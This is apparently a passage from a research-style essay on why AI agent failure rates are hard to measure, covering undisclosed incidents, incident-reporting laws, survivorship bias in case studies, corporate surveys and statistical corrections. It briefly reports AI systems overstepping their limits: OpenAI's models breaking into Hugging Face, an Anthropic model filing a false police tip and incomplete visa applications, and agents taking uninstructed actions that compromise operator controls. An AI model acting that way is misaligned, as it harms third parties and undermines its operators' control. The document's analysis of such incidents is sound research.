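The number of disclosed incidents is slightly uncertain. A second coder disagreed with the original label for all three legal-consequence cases, so Chincholikar and Chawla treat 4 as the main result and 7 as an upper bound. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no disclosure that their search had missed. The miss rate could still be as high as about 7%, but even then roughly nine in ten incidents would be absent from the filings.

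The few disclosed incidents mostly had large financial effects or had led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Firms made no specific disclosure about any of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors, which are probably the group most similar to failures of today's agents.

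It is unclear whether companies disclosed severe incidents more often than limited ones. They disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones, but with so few disclosures, the study would probably have missed even a threefold difference in the disclosure rate.

Chincholikar and Chawla caution that their results don't show that any company broke the law. US companies generally have to tell investors about material events, meaning those that a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider important. If an agent's mistakes cost $5 million at a company with $10 billion in annual profit, the loss is 0.05% of profit and may not be material. An incident may also involve the company only indirectly, or the company may have discussed it in a press release or an earnings call, which the study did not search.

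The study also doesn't establish a disclosure rate for agent failures in general. It covers AI of every kind, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents. When Chincholikar and Chawla left out the five companies with the most incidents, the share of incidents with neither a specific disclosure nor a related legal one fell from 97.7% to 92.5%. Every incident had also attracted enough publicity to enter the database, so the sample excludes failures that nobody outside the company knows about. Companies may be even less likely to disclose those.

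For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski (2026) used language models to classify 9,821 British annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports discussed that risk in a way Jaworski considered substantive. Only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed harm. In the United States, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though the mentions were often generic. These mentions record what companies think could go wrong, so they can't be used to count failures.

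### Which failures must firms report?

Laws written specifically for AI incidents cover few firms and don't require the individual reports to be published.

| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Applies from | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 | No duty to publish |
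| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Outside the postponement of the high-risk rules | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | January 2026 | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Similar to SB 53 | 2027 | No duty to publish |

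Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act go to national authorities, while those under Article 55 go to the EU's AI Office. Neither has to combine the two sets of reports. They also find that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says include incident reporting. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Preparations for enforcement were also behind schedule, and Forkast reports that by June only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that were to oversee the Act.

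SB 53 is aimed at the companies that build the most powerful models. According to Maginative, its thresholds are annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 53 therefore does not cover an insurer that only uses such a model. Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can submit reports too, according to a summary of the bill from Sidley, another law firm.

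The public can't obtain those reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) says legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with parts removed. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes the summaries as anonymised.

More general laws apply to some agent failures. Merken and Scarcella explain that US-listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The owner of a claims agent may therefore have to notify customers if the agent emails their medical records to strangers, but these laws don't apply if it underpays them all by 2%. Records built from such notices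 will contain many data leaks and few wrong decisions, even if wrong decisions are more common.

US policy began to change in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. According to Hoefer, a White House task force then said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for reporting incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. That definition would not cover an agent that misreads an insurance policy while staying within its permissions.

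### Why some firms disclose anyway

A firm may disclose a failure because others are likely to disclose it first if it waits. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the case to argue for stronger requirements to share information.

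In the share-price example, suppose a hidden failure has a 50% chance of coming out, and the share price then drops to $60 because investors also punish the concealment. A silent company can then expect an average share price of a little under $80, slightly less than the $80 it would get by disclosing the failure. Firms should therefore be more willing to disclose failures that outsiders have already noticed than errors in their internal accounts.

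Delay can also hurt a firm's reputation. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company told them about the incident in early October. According to Hoefer, the police criticised the roughly two months it took to detect and report it. A firm that reports promptly can avoid such criticism and give its own account before others do.

### Does a duty to report raise the count?

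Nobody yet knows how much a legal duty to report agent failures would increase the number reported. The main European duty has not taken effect, and California has not yet released its first summary. Chincholikar and Chawla found no rise in specific disclosures over the years they studied, and suggest repeating the study once mandatory reporting begins. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the SEC's rule on cyber incidents to AI, but a rule limited to material incidents would still leave out most small failures.

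Evidence from other fields suggests that reporting rules and incentives can strongly affect how many failures are recorded. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from safety-critical fields in which the design of the reporting system, including whether people could report without punishment, influenced recorded rates. One of the hospital studies they cite found that harmful events might be ten times as common as earlier measurements had suggested. That shows how much a record can miss, but not how many of the missing events would be reported if the law required it. Even then, firms couldn't report failures they never noticed.

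If a duty to report raises the count of failures, anonymised summaries will make the rise harder to interpret, because readers might be unable to tell which of the reported failures were already in the public catalogues.

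## What do published case studies leave out?

Firms that don't disclose their agents' failures often publicise their successes. Most case studies come from the firm that ran the project or the vendor that supplied the software, and most cover projects that lasted. Survivorship bias, a form of selection bias, misleads readers who treat these projects as typical of all the projects that firms started.

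### From 1,000 projects to 110 case studies

Survivorship bias builds in three steps. Firms drop projects whose agents perform badly. Teams then improve the remaining agents by fixing faults and removing tasks they handle poorly. Finally, firms publish accounts of the best results.

Suppose firms start 1,000 projects. In 600 of them the agent fails in 1% of runs, and in the other 400 it fails in 10%. They drop 10% of the projects with reliable agents and 75% of those with unreliable ones. They then publish case studies of 20% of the remaining reliable agents and 2% of the remaining unreliable ones.

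| | Reliable agents | Unreliable agents | Total | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 4.6% |
| Still running | 540 | 100 | 640 | 2.4% |
| Published | 108 | 2 | 110 | 1.2% |

Even if all 110 case studies were accurate, together they would suggest a failure rate about a quarter of the true average. A project with a reliable agent has an 18% chance of becoming a case study, compared with 0.5% for a project with an unreliable one. On average, only two of the published cases would involve an unreliable agent, and there is about a 13% chance that none would.

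The table does not account for improvements made before publication. If the surviving teams halve their agents' failure rates in that time, the published average falls to about 0.6%. The improvement is real, but a firm starting a new project should expect its agent to fail more often than that in the first months.

The case studies understate both averages, and which one matters depends on the question. A firm deciding whether to start a project needs the 4.6% average, because it can't know in advance how reliable its agent will be. The 2.4% average is the better figure for the failure rate of agents in use today, because dropped agents no longer make any runs. This assumes that all surviving agents make the same number of runs.

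Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, describes a database of more than 130 published case studies in which companies cited gains from AI. Nestlé, for example, believes that its internal chatbot cut the time needed to develop ideas from six months to six weeks. Raynovich acknowledges that the database favours successes, but still argues that success at such large companies makes a 95% failure rate impossible. The database can't rule out that rate because it doesn't include a count of the companies that tried. If 2,600 had tried, 130 successes would be a 5% success rate.

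### The best study of deployed agents

*Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan and colleagues, is probably the best study of its kind, because the researchers questioned engineers directly and explain how they recruited them. They interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots. They used snowball sampling, starting with teams they knew at large technology companies and widening the search from there. Whether a team agreed to take part depended on its company's policies.

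Pan and colleagues also advertised a survey at events for agent developers, in an online course and on social networks. They received 306 valid responses and based their main results on the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot. Only 111 respondents stated what stage their system had reached. Most of the 220 excluded responses came from people who had skipped that question, so the cut removed fewer abandoned projects than its size suggests.

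Selection also happened when respondents chose which agent to describe. Pan and colleagues asked those who had worked on several agents to pick either the one they knew best or the one closest to production with the most users. An engineer with one launched agent and three abandoned ones would probably describe the launched one. Most respondents had worked on only one system, which limits the effect. The interview guide included a question about systems abandoned before production, but all 20 published cases were serving users.

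In the survey, 74% of deployed agents rely on people to judge whether their output is correct. Only 31 respondents answered that question, so chance error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 86%. The finding is good evidence that human checking is common among teams whose agents reached users. The 74% is a share of agents, not of runs, and people may check only some of an agent's output. In some of the interviewed teams, a language model scores each response, and experts see the low-scoring ones plus a random sample of the rest.

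The finding also doesn't show that human checking helps agents survive. If 74% of abandoned projects had also used human checkers, the practice would make no difference to survival, and a study of survivors can't rule that out.

The same problem affects the finding that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes, research systems and retired agents to the data, longer runs became more common. They suggest that teams explore autonomy in early experiments and restrict it for production. But firms may have dropped the agents that made long runs rather than shortening their runs. Surveying each project once, at a single stage, can't distinguish these explanations.

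Pan and colleagues don't report how often the agents failed. Even among these survivors, 38% of the 29 respondents who ranked their challenges put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. The study rightly presents its findings as "qualitative evidence" rather than "fixed prevalence estimates".

### Abandoned and reversed deployments

Evidence about dropped projects is thinner and has its own biases. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) combines a practitioner survey with cases from the AIAAIC incident repository. Its researchers searched the repository's notes on organisations' responses for words such as "scrapped" and "suspension", then recorded the stage at which each organisation gave up and its reasons. This method finds systems that became controversial. A prototype that an insurer quietly shelved after a month would not be in the repository.

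Some projects may stall even though their agents work well. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. At four of the companies, experimental agents went beyond anything in regular use. One company in a safety-regulated field had built a group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions, but safety work there required documented limits on a tool's behaviour, which the company couldn't provide for a system whose output varies. The sample favoured people who already knew AI well, and the study doesn't establish how often firms hold back agents that work.

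Other agents fail after launch, and a case study published at launch may stay online long after the firm has switched the agent off. Sinch, a company that sells customer-messaging services, surveyed more than 2,500 senior decision-makers at large enterprises, and about three-quarters said they had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. According to CX Dive, a trade publication, nearly a third named exposure of customer data as the leading cause, and 16% said they could not diagnose what went wrong.

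The Sinch figure counts firms rather than agents. TechRadar's *The most advanced organizations aren't failing less, they're seeing failures sooner* reports that 74% of firms had rolled back at least one agent. If each agent independently had a 5% chance of being rolled back, 74% of firms with 26 agents would have rolled back at least one, as would 81% of firms with 32 agents. Sinch found a rate of 81% among firms with mature controls on their agents and interprets this as a sign that they notice problems sooner, but these firms may simply have more agents.

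### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most widely quoted figure on failed projects comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The projects used many kinds of generative AI, and most were probably not agents.

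The report's summary opens with the claim that 95% of organisations get "zero return" from generative AI. Elsewhere the report uses different units and different definitions of success.

| Part of the report | What is counted | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, opening claim | Organisations | Any return |
| Summary, next claim | Pilots | Millions in value |
| Section on pilots | Custom tools | Reaching production |
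| Note to the main chart | Unstated | A marked, lasting gain in productivity or profit, according to users or executives |
| Methods appendix | Unstated | Deployment beyond the pilot, with measurable indicators |

The 5% success rate appears to come from the chart, which shows that 60% of organisations investigated task-specific AI tools, 20% piloted one and 5% implemented one successfully. The remaining 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. *How 95% escaped into the world* (2026), an essay that traces the claim, calculates that 25% of organisations with a pilot succeeded (5 out of every 20).

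Press coverage dropped these distinctions. Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), an early Fortune story, had a headline stating that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Three days later, Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) observed that investors had treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which wasn't exactly what the report had found. In December an MIT spokesperson described the report as "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work" involving MIT investigators.

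Even the 25% is very uncertain. Challapally and colleagues say the chart's figures come from individual interviews and that sample sizes vary. If the chart covers all 52 organisations, about ten ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. Three successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%.

The report's other figures are hard to reconcile with the chart. According to the report, tools built with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built internally about 33%. Any weighted average of those rates is at least 33%, well above both 5% and 25%. A table in the report labels nearly the same numbers as shares of all deployments. That would remove the contradiction, but it would also mean the numbers aren't success rates.

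Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, could not find support in the report for the 95% figure. In a post reproduced as *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, he points out that the interviewers had a question about return on investment, but the report omits the answers. Challapally and colleagues say they measured returns six months after the pilot, so a pilot that ended in March 2025 could not have been assessed by June. They acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems and may understate success.

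The sample may also overrepresent disappointing results. Challapally and colleagues warn that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties with AI may differ from those that declined. Raynovich adds that Project NANDA develops infrastructure for agents, and the report recommends agents with memory as the remedy for the failures it describes.

Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, asked a different question and found a much lower failure rate. Only 2.5% of the firms it surveyed, all of which already used AI, reported project failure or a negative return. A project that broke even would be a failure under "zero return" but not under Jitterbit's definition. Definitions don't explain the whole gap, though, because Jitterbit also reports that 78% of AI automation projects deliver moderate to high value. Each organisation published a result that suits what it offers.

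Neither survey measured how often agents fail at their tasks. BigDATAwire notes that Challapally and colleagues counted pilots as failures if they brought no sustained profit gains, even if they had some benefit. The most common barrier in their report was people's unwillingness to adopt new tools, ahead of concerns about output quality.

A project with a less reliable agent can even earn a higher return than one with a more reliable agent. Suppose a claims agent costs $50,000 a year and saves $6 on each claim it handles correctly, while each failure costs $20 to fix. At a small insurer with 1,000 claims a year, an agent that fails on 1% of them loses about $44,000. At a large insurer with 100,000 claims, an agent that fails on 10% of them gains $290,000, so a survey of financial returns would record the more reliable agent as the failure.

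### Registering projects at the start

Researchers collecting case studies can avoid survivorship bias only if they list projects before the outcomes are known and then follow every one. Medical researchers similarly enter clinical trials in a public register before recruiting patients.

For agents, a register would need a clear starting point, such as the day an agent first gets access to live data. A later start would miss projects that firms drop during testing, and an earlier one would include every brief experiment. At registration, the firm would state the agent's task, what will count as a failed run and how someone will check. It would then report the number of runs and failures at fixed points, such as after the first 1,000 runs and after a year, so that the record includes the early months, before the firm improved the agent. A firm that stopped a project would report the results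 so far and its reason for stopping.

Challapally and colleagues came close to collecting part of this in retrospect. Their interviewers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many were now deployed at scale. Published totals would have shown what share of pilots survived, provided executives remembered the ones they had dropped. The report doesn't include these totals, and in discussing internal and external projects, the researchers acknowledge that they lack precise data on the number of each.

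Follow-up has to be nearly complete to give a narrow range for the average failure rate. If 900 of 1,000 registered projects report an average failure rate of 3%, the average for all 1,000 must be between 2.7% and 12.7%, whatever happened in the missing 100. If only the 110 published projects in the earlier example report, the average could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 89%.

Pan and colleagues are planning direct audits of deployed systems, which would replace engineers' recollections with observations but still miss agents that never reached deployment. Registration would also be incomplete, because firms would choose whether to join, and an insurer, for example, might register only the projects it felt sure of. Requiring each participating firm to register all its agent projects would prevent such selective registration, although the firms that agreed to this would probably be more careful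 than most.

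## What do surveys of firms measure?

Unlike case studies, which tend to make agents look more reliable than they are, surveys of firms can make failure look almost universal. According to *Human by Design* (2026), a report from the British standards body BSI, 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year.

IBM (2026) reported in October that 80% of the executives it surveyed said an "AI-related incident" had reached their board or top executives in the past year. The polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives for IBM at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*).

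The highest figure comes from a survey that EY (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, released on 3 December. EY reports that 99% of organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention or remediation. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), the respondents were 1,754 senior business and government leaders, and the survey did not assess how severe the incidents were.

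Of these three surveys, only EY's asked about agents alone. IBM's counted agent failures as incidents, but also data exposure, security breaches and wrong decisions by any AI system. Only 35% of its respondents said they ran agents in production, so at least 45% of all respondents reported an incident without having an agent in production. Some of those incidents could still have involved an agent in a pilot or one the firm had since withdrawn.

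Two other surveys covered more serious events. In September, EY published a survey of 202 senior AI executives in the United States. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 36% of those piloting or deploying agents had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. In August, the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 61% of those whose firms test AI before release had seen an agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers.

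| Survey | Respondents | Subject | What counted, in the past year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI, autumn | Businesses | AI | An AI failure | 75% |
| IBM, October | 3,221 executives | AI, including agents | An incident that reached the board or top executives | 80% |
| EY, December | 1,754 leaders | Agents | A problem or near miss that needed intervention | 99% |
| EY, September | 202 US decision-makers | AI | An incident with material negative effects | 36% |
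| VentureBeat, August | 140 readers and panel members | Agents and other AI features | A customer-facing failure after passing tests | 61% |

### Why 99% of firms can have a failure when agents rarely fail

Each percentage in the table is a share of firms with at least one failure, not a share of runs that failed. Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. A run then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and all of a firm's *n* runs succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

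chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs on average, a firm that runs it 50,000 times a year has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure that year. A survey could therefore find that 99% of firms had a failure even if their agents were very reliable.

| Runs in a year | Agent fails 1 in 10,000 | Agent fails 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |
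| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

A small firm that runs an agent 100 times with a 1% failure rate is less likely to report a failure than a large firm that runs one 50,000 times with a 0.01% failure rate. Firms that use agents heavily will nearly always say yes when asked whether an agent has failed, and IBM surveyed only large organisations.

If every firm had the same number of runs and the same failure rate per run, 99% of firms reporting a failure would imply an average of about 4.6 failures per firm. That would be almost 1% of runs if each firm had 500 runs a year, and about one in a million if each had 5 million. Readers can't tell from yes-or-no survey answers which rate is closer to the truth.

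Results this close to 100% are also poor at showing change. If agents became ten times as reliable and firms used them ten times as much, the 99.3% would stay the same. An earlier EY survey also found a result near 100%. *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (Reuters, 2025) reports that nearly every large company that had introduced AI had incurred some initial financial loss from it.

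One bad update can spoil many runs at once, so real failures aren't independent. If the large firm's five expected failures a year came in batches of 50, it would have only about a 10% chance of any failure that year. A firm can also report only the failures it notices. If failures were independent but the firm noticed only one in ten, its chance of noticing at least one that year would be 39% instead of 99.3%.

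Surveys that ask firms for a count of incidents are more informative. In June, IBM published a survey of 2,000 technology chiefs. According to *IBM Study*, a summary of the results, they reported an average of 54 agent incidents in a year, 17% of them high in severity. That is about 108,000 incidents in total, compared with 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry. The two use different definitions, but the gap suggests that little of what firms notice becomes public.

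Without the number of runs, this average can't be turned into a failure rate. It may also be far from the number of incidents at a typical firm. If one firm in ten had 500 incidents and the others had four or five each, the average would still be about 54.

### Near misses and suspicions

EY's 99% includes problems that did no harm because somebody stopped them. EconoTimes reports that, among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with EY's recommended controls and 62% of the others said they had prevented every such action from taking effect. Only 6% of all respondents had the controls, so at most about 37% of respondents knew of an incorrect action that took effect.

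Counting near misses is reasonable for a firm that wants to learn from them, but readers can easily mistake the 99% for the share of firms that suffered harm. The 37% also leaves out wrong actions that nobody noticed, and only 52% of respondents used real-time oversight for most or all of their agents.

Strict wording can lower a survey's result even when the question covers a broader subject. EY got 36% in September when it asked about all kinds of AI, and 99% in December when it asked only about agents. The respondents also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

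Other surveys combine known events with possible ones. In March, 45% of technology executives told EY that their organisation had a "confirmed or suspected" leak of sensitive data because employees used unauthorised AI tools. *Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues* (Hale, 2026) reports that four in five respondents to another survey had experienced an AI security incident or vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has.

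Paligo (2026), a software company, instead asked how often AI gave materially wrong answers or took materially wrong actions, and seven in ten respondents said at least monthly. Asking about frequency distinguishes an isolated incident from a recurring problem, but a heavy user will still report more errors than a light user with the same failure rate.

### Executives who don't know, and sponsors who sell the remedy

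Senior executives seldom watch agents work, so their answers depend on what their staff notice and pass on. This is especially clear with IBM's question, because when the respondent is a top executive, hearing about an incident is nearly the same as the incident reaching the top. Executives at a firm that sends every small error upwards will answer yes more often than those at a firm whose technicians fix errors without reporting them.

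Many firms also lack records to consult. BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025) polled more than 850 business leaders in eight countries. AI Data & Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis* reports that BSI found only 32% of organisations had a process for logging problems with AI tools. In BSI's 2026 study, 47% had a formal process for managing AI incidents, according to Mills's *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (2026). Since 75% reported a failure, at least 28% did so without such a process, and many of them were probably relying on memory.

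Even specialists may not know basic facts about their firms' systems. When ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, asked its European respondents how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 59% said they did not know. How such answers are counted can change a result considerably. Suppose 40 of 100 executives know of a failure, 20 are sure there was none and 40 don't know. The share reporting a failure is 40% if the total includes everyone, or 67% if it leaves out those who don't know. If the survey doesn't offer "don't know" as an answer, the result depends on how those 40 executives guess.

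Commercial polling companies generally recruit from panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. If IBM's 3,221 respondents were a random sample, its 80% figure would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. That margin doesn't account for differences between executives who join such panels and those who don't.

The sponsors also have something to sell. Nordqvist points out that IBM sells AI technology and consulting. EY advises companies on managing AI, and BSI sells certification and training. A sponsor can get an alarming result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the question, the respondents and the headline. EY's December headline was that organisations with connected agent controls were more likely to report greater savings. Only 6% of respondents had those controls in full, so the other 94% are potential customers. EconoTimes notes that the survey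 doesn't show that the controls caused the savings.

A sponsor that sells automation may prefer a low failure figure, as Jitterbit's figure of 2.5% for failed projects suggests. Readers therefore can't correct for sponsorship by lowering every failure figure.

### Did firms lose trust in agents in August 2026?

VentureBeat asked firms with autonomous agents whether they let any agent change live systems after automated tests but no human review, or were building towards that within a year. The share saying yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Plumb calls this a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations, but the two surveys had separate groups of respondents, all of whom chose to take part.

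One known difference between the groups is that people with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. This can't explain the fall, because these buyers were the more trusting group in July. That month, 88% of buyers said yes, which implies that about 65% of everyone else did, assuming buyers made up the same share of respondents at firms with agents as in the whole survey. At those rates, the larger share of buyers in August should have raised the overall figure to about 77%. But the share of buyers who said yes fell to 61%.

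Chance alone is also an unlikely explanation. About 118 of the August respondents had autonomous agents, which gives a margin of error of roughly 9 points around the 56%. If the July group was of similar size, random variation would rarely produce a 19-point fall.

But the groups may have differed in ways that VentureBeat didn't adjust for, such as industry or firm size. The share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Firms rarely adopt new testing tools that fast, so the August survey probably reached a different kind of firm. Opinion may have changed too, which VentureBeat could check by asking the same firms the same question twice.

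The question also combines firms that already allowed such changes (32% in August) with firms that were working towards allowing them (24%). If a firm postpones its plan, the total falls even though its agents do nothing differently.

### What an official survey could ask

Official statisticians can avoid much of the selection problem by drawing firms at random from a business register. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks about AI in its regular Business Insights and Conditions Survey. In June 2026, about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten and 49% of those with 250 or more.

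The British Chambers of Commerce, a business association, found that a much higher share of firms, 54%, were actively using AI, according to ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption*. Firm size can't explain the difference, since 54% is higher than the official figure even for the largest firms. Differences in question wording may explain some of it, and firms that answer a chamber of commerce's questions about AI may be keener users than most. If two surveys can differ by 19 points on whether a firm uses AI, they could easily differ by more on whether its AI failed.

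Firms can also decline to answer ONS, but ONS knows which firms it approached and can check whether some kinds of firm answered less often. Such a survey would need several more questions to estimate a failure rate for agents.

| Question | Use of the answer |
|---|---|
| Did an AI system take actions for your firm last month, such as sending messages or changing records? | Separates agents from other AI |
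| How many runs did these agents make? | Gives the denominator |
| How many runs did someone check, and how did they choose them? | Shows how much failure could have gone unnoticed |
| How many of the checked runs failed, and in how many did a wrong action take effect? | Gives the numerator and separates out near misses |
| Do these numbers come from logs or from an estimate? | Shows how far to trust them |

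The survey would have to define a run and a failure, and allow "don't know" as an answer to every question that asks for a number. Asking about a month is better than asking about a year because many firms delete their logs and fewer respondents would have to rely on memory.

To estimate the share of runs that fail, statisticians would divide total failures by total runs, weighting each firm's counts by one over its chance of selection. Suppose 900 small firms each have 100 runs and a failure rate of 2%, and 100 large firms each have 100,000 runs and a failure rate of 0.1%. If every firm notices every failure, about 88% of firms will report at least one. The average firm's failure rate is 1.8%, but only 0.12% of all runs fail, because the large firms account for 99% of the runs.

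Firms might understate their failures even to a statistics office, although some methods of questioning protect individual answers. The survey would also randomly sample firms rather than agent runs. If a firm checks only the runs that look suspicious, its failures per checked run will overstate its failure rate, while its failures per run will leave out any failures in the runs it didn't check.

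## Can the existing record be corrected?

Until statistics offices ask firms for counts of runs and failures, analysts have to work with existing incident lists, session logs and bug reports. Statisticians have several ways to correct an incomplete record, but each requires some assumption about what is missing, and some require much stronger assumptions than others.

### Reweighting to known shares of use

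Reweighting corrects a collection that contains too much of one kind of use and too little of another. An analyst divides the collected runs into groups, calculates each group's failure rate, and averages these rates according to each group's share of real use:

corrected failure rate = sum over all groups of (share of real use × failure rate in the collection)

Suppose 90% of the sessions in a collection of shared logs are coding, which fail 5% of the time, and 10% are office work, which fail 15% of the time. The uncorrected failure rate is 6%. If coding and office work each make up half of real use, the corrected rate is 10%.

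Reweighting the collected runs to correct the balance between coding and office work assumes that, within each group, they fail as often as the runs outside the collection. If developers are twice as likely to share a session that failed as one that succeeded, a true failure rate of 5% will look like 9.5% in the logs, and reweighting can't remove that error.

Reweighting also fails when a group has no records, because there is nothing to weight. Suppose coding makes up 50% of use, office work 30% and payments 20%, and nobody has shared any logs from payments agents. Coding and office work together contribute 7 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The total could be anything from 7%, if payments agents never fail, to 27%, if they always do. Having very few records is almost as bad. When Kumar and colleagues standardised their Registry, changing the outcome of a single record could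 have cut the 41% harm share for approval-gated systems to about 20%.

Incident lists contain only failures, so this formula can't turn them into a failure rate. An analyst with a list of 50 coding failures and 5 payments failures can't tell how often either kind of agent fails, even if they know exactly how much people use each.

### Estimating missing incidents from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture is a method that biologists use to count animals. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. Analysts can treat two incident lists as two catches. If the lists hold *n*₁ and *n*₂ incidents, and *m* incidents appear on both, then

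estimated total *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For example, if one list has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear on both, the second list includes 20% of the incidents on the first. If its 200 incidents are also 20% of all incidents, the total would be 1,000. The two lists together contain 440 different incidents, so 560 would be missing from both.

The estimate is valid only if being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Lists built from news don't meet this condition because newsworthy incidents are more likely to appear on all of them. In the following invented example, 200 of 2,000 incidents are newsworthy.

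| | Newsworthy | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Chance of entering each list | 0.8 | 0.02 | |
| Expected on each list | 160 | 36 | 196 |
| Expected on both lists | 128 | 0.7 | 129 |

The formula gives 196 × 196 / 129, or about 298 incidents, when there are 2,000. The two lists together name about 263 different incidents, so the estimate accounts for only about 35 of the more than 1,700 that are missing. The lists are nearly complete only for newsworthy incidents, but the large overlap would lead an analyst to conclude that they are nearly complete for all incidents.

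If the analyst could tell the two groups apart, estimating each separately from the expected counts would give the right totals of 200 and 1,800. But there is a 49% chance that no quiet incident appears on both lists, in which case the formula divides by zero.

Copying between lists makes the estimate too low as well. The Registry draws partly on older incident databases, so an incident in one of those was more likely to enter the Registry. Kumar and colleagues caution that duplicate reports can't be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed or found. But a list of news stories and a list of GitHub bug reports may have almost no entries in common simply because they cover different kinds of failure, and the formula would then give far too high a total.

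Researchers who count killings have the same problem. Lum and Ball's *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (2015) notes that lists of homicides favour well-known victims killed in daylight, in cities and in front of bystanders willing to report the crime. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had used two databases to estimate that police committed about 7,427 homicides over eight years, or roughly 930 a year (Ball and Lum, *How many police homicides in the US?*). After adjusting for dependence between the databases, their estimate was an average of 1,250 a year, a figure cited in Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues' *Correction* (2017). To make the adjustment, Ball and Lum extrapolated from their work in five other countries, including Colombia and Syria (HRDAG, *That Higher Count Of Police Killings May Still Be 25 Percent Too Low*, 2015). This assumes that American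 databases overlap in a similar way.

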